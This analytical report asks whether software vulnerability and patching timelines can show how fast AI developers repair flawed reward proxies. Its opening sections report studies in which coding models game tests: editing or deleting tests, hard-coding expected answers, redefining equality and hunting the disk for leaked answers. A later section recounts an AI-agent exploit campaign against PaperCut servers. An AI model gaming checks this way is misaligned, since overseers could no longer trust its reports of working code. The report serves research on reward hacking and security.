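# Software exploitation speed versus patching speed as evidence about repairing AI reward proxies

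## What is being compared, and the argument in steps

In computer security, exploitation speed is how quickly attackers exploit a software flaw. Patching speed is how quickly the software's makers fix the flaw and its users install the fix. Researchers have gathered data on both since the 1990s. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They train the systems on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and they correct the stand-ins when the systems come to score well in ways nobody wanted. It is an open question whether developers can keep doing this as the systems grow more capable. The security data may bear on that question because it comes from a long history of people repairing flaws while others try to exploit them.

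### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue here, needs a numerical reward for each thing the system tries, but most goals do not come with a number. A company that wants an AI agent to fix bugs cannot compute whether a bug is properly fixed, so it runs automated tests on the agent's code and gives a reward if they pass. Other proxies are reward models, which are neural networks that predict human ratings, and rubrics, which are written criteria that another AI model applies. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), one reason such measures fall short from the start is that people often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

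Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimizes for it. Passing tests correlates with good bug fixes when programmers write code in the ordinary way, but training can break that correlation. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that training reinforces any behavior that satisfies the reward, including behavior that violates the intent behind it. The result is reward hacking, which is scoring well on a proxy in ways its designers did not want.

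For example, a function that checks whether a number is prime might wrongly return false for 7, causing a test of that case to fail. The agent can repair the function. If it has permission to edit the test file, it can also change the test to accept the wrong answer, or delete the test. All three options leave no failing tests and earn the same reward.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often finished models take such routes. They altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. They counted every pass as a cheat because no honest solution could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% in a comparable set of short algorithmic problems. Some models edited the tests. Others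 wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but left the other methods open. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on the original, unaltered tasks.

One way to measure the gap between proxy and goal is to score the same work with two evaluators. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a leaky evaluator for the reward during training and a strict one only for auditing. If ρ_L is the share of submissions that pass the leaky evaluator and ρ_S the share that pass the strict one, then ρ_L − ρ_S estimates how much of the apparent success is hacking, though only approximately, because the strict evaluator is also a proxy.

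### The reply that proxies can be corrected

One view is that developers do not need a perfect proxy, because they can watch for hacking, change the proxy when hacking appears, and continue training. The Qwen Team similarly argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks alongside the model. Some developers also look for flaws before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the language model's developers used a dedicated "hack agent" to probe their training environments for weaknesses. The agent found many routes to hacking that the developers had not seen during training and that their cleanup procedures did not cover.

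Whether this reply succeeds depends on how quickly developers fix flaws in the proxy. Once training has found a flaw, each use of it earns a reward and makes further use more likely until the flaw is fixed. A later correction therefore has more learned behavior to undo, and changing the proxy does not by itself undo it. Gui placed coding models in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tested still searched for them in the project's version history and then, in some cases, across the whole disk. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak, where the models learned the shortcut. This is an interpretation, since Gui studied finished models and did not train any, but it fits the finding that models rarely searched for answers on easy problems and often did so on hard ones, where an honest attempt had stalled.

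Proxy repair means finding a flaw in the proxy, changing the proxy, and correcting the system that trained on it. Each flaw does limited damage if developers complete that cycle faster than training turns up new flaws, but uncorrected flaws pile up if they are slower. The reply is a claim about these two speeds, and people have tried to measure both in software security.

### The life of a vulnerability

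A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) models a vulnerability's life cycle with these states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting occurs when someone packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. Death occurs when too few vulnerable systems remain to matter. Birth, discovery and disclosure must happen in that order, but the states between disclosure and death can occur in any order. Later frameworks, reviewed in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), added dates for when the software's maker learns of the flaw and when a user installs the fix. Drawing on this work, this report uses seven stages: introduced, discovered, reported, disclosed, exploited, fixed, and patch installed.

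A recent case, PHP2Shell, went through all seven, though not in that order. PHP2Shell is the nickname of two related flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that both flaws had been there for more than a decade. In the better documented of the two, a request that used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment could leave half-built internal data behind. PHP would later treat that data as valid, which an attacker could exploit to run code on the server.

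*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes how the memory flaw was discovered. In 2024, a developer fixing a different problem noticed the first signs of it. The security team suspected that an attack might be possible but found no working route, and every fix it considered had serious drawbacks, such as breaking older programs. Work stalled and restarted over months, a delay the Foundation calls a structural failure. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. By then, at least three parties had found the flaw independently.

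*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, before a fix was available. The flaws' identifiers in CVE, the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities, leaked online on October 20, two days before the planned release, and the PHP project published corrected versions on October 21. Installation then lagged, and *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026) estimated that about three in four of the PHP services that reveal their version were running branches too old to have an official fix.

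Security researchers turn such dates into intervals:

- Time to fix runs from the moment the maker learns of a vulnerability to the release of a patch. For the memory flaw it was 71 days counted from the August report, and about two years counted from the first signs.
- Time to exploit runs from disclosure or patch release, depending on the source, to the first known exploitation, and is negative if exploitation came first. Measured from the patch, it was minus four days if attempts count. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first successful attack on one of that company's own sensors to October 28, which would make the figure plus seven.
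- Deployment time runs from a patch's release to its installation on the affected systems.
- The exposure window is the whole period in which attackers can get into a given system through a given flaw. It differs from one system to the next, because owners install patches at different times.

The last stage was already the weak one in the 1990s. Arbaugh and colleagues used records from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that collects reports of break-ins, to study three flaws. In each case a patch existed at least a month before the break-ins reported to the center. One flaw was in phf, a small program bundled with popular web servers. The person who found the flaw published the details on February 5, 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. An attack script appeared in June, and break-ins rose sharply in August and continued until November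 1998.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new case will go. For example, a city can estimate how late its new bridge will be by looking at how late other bridges were. But any case belongs to many classes (all bridges, bridges over tidal rivers, projects by the same contractor), and these may lead to different estimates, so anyone who picks one should explain why.

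The problem arises within software security as well. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy worked with a database of 418,263 CVE records and found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 CVEs, fewer than one in a hundred. If the class is all disclosed vulnerabilities, one would conclude that attackers leave nearly every flaw alone. But a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities includes only flaws that its maintainers have judged attackers to be using. Arbaugh and colleagues selected even more narrowly, choosing the three flaws with the most incidents, so those histories show how bad exploitation can get but are a poor guide to the typical flaw.

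The choice of software also needs a defense. Tax authorities close loopholes, email providers retrain spam filters, and hospitals change antibiotics as bacteria grow resistant. Each is a contest between exploitation and repair that could serve as the reference class for AI proxies. Software is convenient to study because it has many cases with recorded dates, but expecting AI training to go the same way requires an argument that the two share the relevant causes.

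### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Flaws in reward proxies resemble software vulnerabilities.
2. The software record shows whether repair keeps harm bounded when attackers adapt.
3. The causes of that outcome are also present in AI training.
4. So the software record is evidence about whether proxy repair will keep harm bounded.

Premise 1 relies on a structure that the two cases share. In both, someone writes rules to allow some things and exclude others, the rules have gaps that their writers did not see, and a search finds the gaps. In premise 2, "bounded" means that harm stays below some tolerable level and does not keep growing as attackers improve, and "adapt" means that attackers change their methods in response to each repair. The argument depends most on premise 3. If software stayed tolerably safe because, say, police arrest some attackers, we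 can learn little from the record about a training process, where there is no one to arrest. Step 4 is only the claim that the record is evidence, which can be weak or strong.

The argument relies on these pairings, here applied to the agent that edits its tests:

| Software security | AI training | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Optimizer: the training process that pushes the system toward higher reward | Training that reinforces whatever makes the tests pass |
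| Vulnerability | Proxy flaw | The agent can edit the tests that determine its reward |
| Patch | Changed reward | Read-only tests, or no reward for attempts that edit them |
| Deployment: users install the patch | Retraining on the changed reward | More training, until the agent no longer tries to edit tests |

Unlike an attacker, an optimizer is not a person and has no motive. This and other differences may undermine the pairings, but that is a separate question from what the argument is.

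Optimists and pessimists about proxy repair can both use this argument, because its four steps don't settle which side the evidence supports. An optimist can cite Arbaugh and colleagues' finding that nearly all the break-ins they studied could have been prevented by existing patches, which means the repairers had been fast enough but users had not installed the fixes. The optimist can add that the PHP project got fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release, and that the mass break-ins Whittaker and others had expected did not come in the first days. Similarly, in AI training, the Qwen Team used better task selection and monitoring of the agent's behavior to cut the share of benchmark tasks its model solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56%.

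A pessimist can use much of the same evidence. The PHP flaws went unnoticed for over a decade and unrepaired for about two years after the first signs. Attackers were exploiting them before the patch came out, and many servers had no official fix to install. The phf break-ins continued for more than two years after the fix. On AI, the pessimist can also quote the Qwen Team, which calls reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched" and considers it an inevitable result of optimizing hard for an imperfect objective.

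Even a single episode can be hard to judge. Six weeks after the patch, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Whittaker credits the quiet first days partly to coordination among defenders and partly to luck, since the flaws were difficult to exploit. Optimists will give coordination more of the credit than pessimists will.

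## Time to exploit: how it is measured and what the numbers show

Sources start the clock for time to exploit at different events. If D is the date of public disclosure, P the date of the patch and E the date of first exploitation, some sources compute E − D and others compute E − P. The two results differ by the time the public waited for the patch:

E − P = (E − D) − (P − D)

For most flaws, the wait between disclosure and patch is short. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, studied 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 and found that 59% were patched on the day of disclosure. But one Windows flaw in their sample was disclosed in December 2018 and not patched until May 2019. If attackers had first used it in February 2019, its time to exploit would have been about two months counted from disclosure, but about minus three months counted from the patch.

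The end of the interval is harder to date, because nobody tracks when a flaw is first attacked anywhere in the world. Researchers use the earliest evidence they can find, such as a trace in a victim's logs, a hit on a honeypot (a decoy server that attracts attacks), or the day a catalog listed the flaw as exploited. Some datasets also use the day someone published exploit code, although publication does not show that anyone attacked a real system.

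Four recent sources combine these events in different ways. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is the annual report of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) analyzes the firm VulnCheck's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, combine several such catalogs with other open records. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) replots the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset that pairs CVEs with exploits.

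| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch release | First reported exploitation | Mean of −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| Garrity | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Public disclosure | Earliest evidence, usually a catalog listing | Median of 298 days (exploitation after disclosure only) |
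| *Certifying Ghosts* | Disclosure | First trusted exploit, which may be published code | Median of 0 days (2025–26) |

These figures range from a week before the patch to ten months after disclosure. Much of the spread comes from which events are timed and which cases are included.

### Mandiant's falling average

People who argue that attackers are getting faster usually cite Mandiant's time-to-exploit series. Information Security Buzz collected the figures up to 2023, and Mandiant gives those for 2024 and 2025.

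| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant analyzed 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. Of these, 97 were zero-days, which attackers used before a patch was available, and 41 were n-days, which they first used afterwards. The mean time to exploit includes both groups, counting days before the patch as negative and days after it as positive, which is how it could later fall below zero.

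For 97 of the 138 flaws, users had no patch to install when the attacks began, and for the other 41 they usually had longer than five days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers exploited 12% of the n-days within one day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, and that only two took more than six months. The five-day figure is therefore not the time users had to install a patch, although some readers took it that way. One security executive told Information Security Buzz that what once took a month to patch now required action within five days.

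The n-day figures are also more useful than the zero-day figures for judging whether repair keeps up with attackers who adapt. An attacker who exploits a flaw after its patch may be reacting to the patch or to the publicity around it. A zero-day attacker found the flaw without that help, so the time between the first exploit and the patch mostly reflects how long defenders took to notice and fix the flaw.

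The samples behind the averages changed over the years. Metrick and colleagues included flaws of any age that attackers exploited during the study period. Two of them had CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012, and their first known exploitation came in 2019. If the patches date from the years in the CVE numbers, the lags were about nine and seven years, and these two flaws would add about 97 days to the mean of a 60-flaw sample ((9 + 7) × 365 / 60). A mean of 63 days for the same period implies that either the analysts left such cases out or zero-days with long leads offset them. The 2023 sample contains only flaws disclosed in 2023, so it cannot include a nine-year lag. Some of the drop since 2018 may come from this narrower rule.

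Exploitation also probably tends to start earlier than Mandiant's dates suggest. Reports often give only a month or a quarter, in which case the analysts assume the latest plausible date, and some early attacks go unnoticed. The measured average would therefore fall if investigators got better at spotting early attacks, even if attackers did nothing differently. CPO Magazine raises better detection as a possible explanation for both the 2023 surge in zero-days and the long decline in the average.

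### How the mix of cases moves the mean

An average over zero-days and n-days can change sign even if no attack comes any sooner. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 15 days before the patch and three flaws 20 days after it. The mean is

(7 × (−15) + 3 × 20) / 10 = −4.5 days.

Now suppose they exploit five flaws 15 days before the patch and five flaws 20 days after it. The mean is

(5 × (−15) + 5 × 20) / 10 = +2.5 days.

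The lead and the lag are the same in both cases, and only the proportions differ. In general, if z is the share of zero-days, L their average lead before the patch, and G the average lag of n-days after it, then

mean = (1 − z) × G − z × L.

The mean is negative when z exceeds G / (G + L), which in this example is 20/35, or about 57%.

Mandiant's mix did shift. Information Security Buzz puts the share of zero-days at 62% for 2021–22 and 70% for 2023, while the mean fell from 32 days to 5. The formula can test whether the mix alone could have done this. If the average lead and lag stayed the same in both periods, they must satisfy

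0.38 × G − 0.62 × L = 32 and 0.30 × G − 0.70 × L = 5.

The only solution is a lag of about 241 days and a lead of about 96. But 39 of the 41 n-days in 2023 were exploited within six months of the patch, so their average lag cannot have been 241 days. A lag of 50 days and a lead of 14 would fit the 2023 data much better, and with those values the rise in the zero-day share from 62% to 70% explains only about 5 days of the 27-day fall in the mean. This rough calculation assumes that the analysts averaged all the cases, but it suggests that the timing of the attacks changed too. Help Net Security also attributes the fall to both the larger share of zero-days and faster exploitation of n-days. In earlier years, at least a quarter of the n-days had taken more than six months to be exploited.

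The mean time to exploit fell below zero in 2024, but the median was already negative in 2018–19, when the published mean was 63 days. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers had exploited 42% of the flaws in their sample after the patch, which leaves 58% as zero-days. The median is negative whenever more than half of the flaws are zero-days. A minority of slow cases kept the mean positive until 2024, when they no longer outweighed the rest.

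The same gap between mean and median appears in data on published exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) examined 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize the result as a median time to publication of 2 days and a mean of 91. The median better shows how soon code usually appears, but neither number describes both the quick majority and the long tail. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report cases before and after each starting event separately.

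### What the catalogs show

VulnCheck's data gives a less dramatic picture of recent years. Garrity measured the time from CVE publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation for the 495 vulnerabilities that the firm added to its catalog in the first half of 2026. The median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, but the share with evidence of exploitation on or before publication day fell from 28.93% to 23.43%.

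These two results are compatible. The median depends on flaws in the middle of the ranking, which attackers exploited months after publication, while the publication-day share depends on the fastest cases. The slower exploitations came sooner, but publication-day exploitations made up a slightly smaller share. The number of CVEs that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed. Garrity counted about 200 in the first half of 2026, against comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

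About a quarter of VulnCheck's cases involve exploitation by publication day, whereas 70% of Mandiant's 2023 cases were zero-days. The two measures differ, since a flaw can be exploited after its CVE is published but before its patch comes out, which makes it a zero-day that fails VulnCheck's test. The two firms also collect different cases. VulnCheck adds old flaws when new evidence of exploitation appears. A third of its additions in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other source. A catalog with different contributors would contain different flaws and probably show different timing.

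Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's November 2026 study shows how much the measured time to exploit can depend on the evidence used. It covers 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation, nearly all of them CVEs. For 2,389 of these, the evidence came after disclosure, by a median of 298 days, with the middle half ranging from about 28 days to about three and a half years. For another 69, the evidence came before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days.

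The 298-day figure is a poor estimate of how long attackers wait. About two-thirds of the exploitation dates in the study are the dates when a catalog listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Only 875 are first detections by honeypots or similar systems, which detect only the attacks that reach them. Catalogs also add old cases in batches. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed 287 flaws on the day it launched its catalog in 2021, although attackers had exploited many of them earlier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 1,041 exploitation dates on such batch days and excluded them from the intervals.

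An earlier version of the measurement contained a larger error. A program that collected entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, recorded each entry as an observed attack. These entries supplied 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%. When the researchers reclassified them as published code, the number of identifiers with evidence of exploitation fell to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. The researchers found the error because they had recorded where every date came from. Later corrections and new data produced the final figures.

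They also tried to measure the interval that Mandiant reports, between exploitation and the patch. Only 590 of the identifiers, or 15.7%, had a dated patch in the open records, and 455 remained after they set aside batch days. Evidence of the patch came first in 307 cases, evidence of exploitation came first in 59, and the order was unclear in 89. The researchers warn against reading this as the opposite of Mandiant's result, because in most of the 307 cases the exploitation date is the date of a catalog listing, and the first attack may have come well before it. Many of the patch dates are also late, because they mark when a distributor such as Red Hat packaged the fix.

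The Zero Day Clock shows the steepest decline. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that the median time from disclosure to the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The dataset has 3,549 pairs from ten sources, including CISA's catalog, Exploit-DB and Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing exploits. It therefore mixes reports of attacks with published code, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had to separate. The median is exactly zero partly because many sources record only the day. The 2026 figures are based on about 73 cases.

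If the dataset groups flaws by year of disclosure, it also makes recent exploitation look faster, because the slow cases from recent years have not happened yet. The snapshot dates from July 1, 2026, when a flaw disclosed in 2025 had been public for at most 546 days. It could not have shown a lag of 771 days, whereas a flaw disclosed in 2018 could have, because it had been public for about eight years. The bias is smaller in VulnCheck's figures, which group flaws by when the evidence of exploitation appeared.

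Together, the sources support a modest increase in how quickly vulnerabilities are exploited after disclosure. Mandiant's n-days were exploited sooner in 2023 than in earlier years, and VulnCheck's median time to exploit fell in 2026. None of the sources can establish that attackers as a whole became faster by the amounts in the headline averages.

### AI and the writing of exploits

Capable AI agents cannot explain most of the fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit, which had already dropped to 5 days in 2023 and turned negative in 2024, before such agents were widespread. In 2025, attackers were using language models for tasks such as writing convincing messages to victims, but Mandiant did not regard breaches as the direct result of AI. It still traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

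An attack on PaperCut in August and September 2026 is more direct evidence that AI speeds up the writing of exploits. PaperCut NG and MF are programs that organizations run on their own servers to manage printing. An attacker could combine two flaws in them to take over a server without a password. The first let an outsider change the program's configuration, and the second let them use a database setting to run code. PaperCut published an advisory on August 27 and, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026), issued emergency patches the same day.

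GreyNoise (2026) reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The main steps on August 31, in UTC, were these:

- At 14:44 the agents set up an empty workspace, downloaded the advisory and copies of PaperCut from before and after the patch, and searched the internet for existing exploits.
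- By 15:54 they were comparing the two versions to find what the patch had changed, and were developing exploits and testing them on servers in Africa.
- At 16:35 they built a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server.
- At 18:39 they ran code on a real victim's server in Australia, just under four hours after starting.
- At 21:00 they confirmed that they had administrator control of that victim's whole network.

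The attacker launched the full campaign the next morning with hundreds of agents. They broke into 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2, the campaign had compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. But GreyNoise saw the attacker gain control of the whole network at only 12 organizations, and in at least one case an ordinary web firewall stopped the attack.

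The four hours measure working time, from an empty folder to a successful attack, so they are a closer measure of how fast exploits are written than anything in the catalogs. But no one knows how long the same person would have needed without AI, or how much the agents took from already published exploits. Attackers also exploited some flaws quickly before these tools existed. Metrick and colleagues recorded two flaws from 2018 that were exploited within hours of the patch.

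The clearer change is in how much one person can do. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) examined files that an attacker had left exposed on a server and concluded that AI had helped mainly by reducing human effort. The techniques were familiar, but AI agents did much of the research, debugging and target tracking that would otherwise have required a team.

Little of this would appear in the usual statistics. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that PaperCut was already investigating attacks on its customers when it published the advisory. The flaws therefore count as zero-days, and their time to exploit would be the same without the AI-assisted campaign. Time to exploit records only the first known attack on each flaw, but later attackers can outnumber the first ones. In a 2025 case involving the business software SAP NetWeaver,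 Mandiant tracked at least four groups that probably exploited a flaw before the patch, and six more that began afterwards.

The same limit applies to VulnCheck's steady count of quick exploitations. Garrity took the data for the first half of 2026 as a sign that AI's impact so far had been "real but modest". That is a fair reading of how many flaws attackers exploit early, but the count doesn't measure how many systems they can break into once they have an exploit. The PaperCut campaign reached hundreds of systems in two days.

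## Zero-days: exploitation before anyone can repair

Most flaws are never exploited. Some are never found, and others are patched without attackers ever using them. An exploited flaw is a zero-day if attackers first use it before a patch is publicly available, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards.

Definitions of a zero-day vary. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition above for Google's annual count. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) requires exploitation before public disclosure, which would exclude a flaw that attackers first exploited after someone published it without a patch. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND, applies the term to any flaw without a public patch, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

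### Detection lag and repair lag

While attackers exploit a zero-day, the software's maker either does not know about the flaw or knows and has not yet released a patch. Detection lag is the time from the first exploitation until the maker learns of the flaw. Repair lag is the time from then until the patch. If E and P are again the dates of first exploitation and of the patch, and K is the date the maker learns of the flaw, then

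P − E = (K − E) + (P − K).

If the maker already knew of the flaw when the attacks began, there is no detection lag, and all of P − E is repair lag.

Faster patching shortens only the repair lag. Suppose attackers use a flaw for 300 days before the maker hears of it, and the maker then needs 30 days to release a patch. Halving the patching time cuts the total exposure from 330 days to 315, or by less than 5%.

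The PHP project knew about the PHP flaws before the first attacks in October 2026, so there was no detection lag, and a faster fix would have prevented the zero-day attacks. Charrier and colleagues describe a different case, in which criminals were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite by August 9, 2025, and perhaps a month earlier. Google began tracking the campaign in late September, when executives at many organizations received emails from people claiming to have stolen their data. If Oracle also learned of the flaw only then, it could not have started on a patch until about seven weeks after August 9.

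Promptly patching known flaws can still block some zero-day attacks, because attackers often need to exploit several flaws in sequence. In late 2025 Google obtained an exploit for SonicWall remote-access devices that combined three flaws. The first two let an attacker log in and run code, and SonicWall had already patched both. The third, a zero-day, gave full control of the device, but an attacker could reach it only from inside. Google saw it used only together with the second flaw, which SonicWall had fixed in a March 2024 update, so this exploit should have failed on any device with that update. SonicWall had released the fix silently, without a CVE number, which gave owners little reason to install it quickly.

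The same distinction applies to AI training. A developer who can change a reward function within an hour gains nothing from that speed until someone notices the reward hacking.

### How long attacks go unnoticed

In a study first published in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras measured how long zero-day attacks last. Investigators usually learn of these attacks late, so the two researchers searched old records from the antivirus company Symantec to find when the attacks began. They took known vulnerabilities, looked up which malicious programs exploited them, and used antivirus detections to identify the exact files. They then searched a log of downloads on 11 million Windows computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

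They found 18 such vulnerabilities, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. Some probably began earlier than the data show, because the log started in February 2008.

The 312-day average runs until public disclosure, and a maker may know of a flaw for some time before that, so not all of it is detection lag. Bilge and Dumitras cite an earlier finding that 80% of vulnerabilities in 2007 were discovered more than 30 days before disclosure. They could seldom tell when a maker had learned of a flaw, so their data cannot show how much of the average could have been removed by faster patching.

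Most of these attacks were small while they remained secret. Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The main exceptions were widespread infections such as the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. After disclosure, the volume of attacks, measured by the number of different malicious files, rose by up to 100,000 times. Attackers can make many files from one exploit by repackaging it, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase. Most of these flaws therefore had the fewest victims in the months before disclosure, which faster patching could not shorten, though a small attack on a chosen target can still do serious damage.

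The method could not detect attacks through websites or through files that are not programs, and it missed some attacks on narrow targets. It did not find most of the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had listed for the same four years.

### How long flaws stay secret

For a RAND study of zero-days from the attackers' side, Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group, which they call BUSBY, that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The records run from 2002 to 2016 and give, for many exploits, the dates when the group found the flaw, when it had a working exploit and when the flaw became public. The records do not show whether customers used the exploits in attacks.

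Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those that had become public would have underestimated how long flaws stay secret. Ablon and Bogart instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients still alive at the end of a trial. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, they estimated that a flaw became public an average of 6.9 years after the group discovered it. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was open made no statistically significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

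Writing the exploit took little of that time. The median time from finding a flaw to having a reliable exploit was 22 days, and 71% of exploits were ready within 31 days. These times predate AI coding agents. Ablon and Bogart did not measure how long it took to find the flaws, which their interviewees said generally takes longer.

Programmers had removed 21 of the 207 flaws without recognizing them, by rewriting the surrounding code for other reasons, which left older versions open to attack. Researchers in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that ordinary code changes ended more of their exploits than rediscovery did. None of those interviewed believed that a customer's use of an exploit had revealed it, though they had little way of knowing, since customers do not tell them how they use what they buy. If they are right, detection lag can last for years even while attacks are under way.

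### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Detection lag can also end when a defender independently finds the flaw attackers are using. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Ablon and Bogart found that in a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the rate at 12.7% across 2,679 flaws, most of them serious, in four open-source products. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties reported it before the patch. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

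The gap is wider over short periods:

| Flaws | Found again within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile (median) | 0% | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Part of the difference at one year comes from how Ablon and Bogart calculated their figure. The 5.76% is a median over the years of the study, and the stockpile behind it included flaws whose status was uncertain. Their estimate of average life came from the 127 clearer cases and assumed a constant risk of discovery. With an average life of 6.9 years, that risk is

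1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5% per year,

which lies within the range that Herr and colleagues found. Over 90 days, though, the same assumption gives only about 3.5%, still far below the rates for Chrome and Android.

The rest of the gap probably comes from who was searching and what they were looking for. Many people who report flaws to Google or Mozilla use similar automated tools, and companies pay them for what they find, so they tend to find the same accessible flaws. The private group wanted flaws it could use in an attack and may have searched differently. The two studies also recorded different events, since Herr and colleagues counted a second private report, while RAND counted a flaw only if it became public.

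Record-keeping affects the results too. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so a project that patches quickly will record few duplicates. OpenSSL's figure rests on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. Two parties found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. Errors can also inflate the rate. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first version of their paper, *What You See Is What You Get*. The corrected version left out duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and repeat reports from the same person, and the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

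RAND's figure is the better guide to how soon defenders will find a flaw that skilled attackers already hold, because it is based on such flaws. Neither study measures how often two attackers secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of governments that keep flaws to themselves are most concerned with this question.

### Google's yearly counts

Google publishes the best-known count of zero-days that attackers have used. Charrier and colleagues give these figures:

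| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In mobile operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Used by espionage groups linked to China | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Used by financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The totals change after publication as investigators uncover older attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's earlier counts as 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024. The figure for 2025 will probably rise too.

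Attackers have moved toward products that organizations use. These products accounted for 37% of zero-days in Google's original 2023 figures and 48% (43 flaws) in 2025. About half of the 43 were in security and networking products. Charrier and colleagues count 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, which connect an organization's network to the internet. They think the true number is higher because most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal a break-in. Attackers are therefore choosing targets where detection lag is likely to be long.

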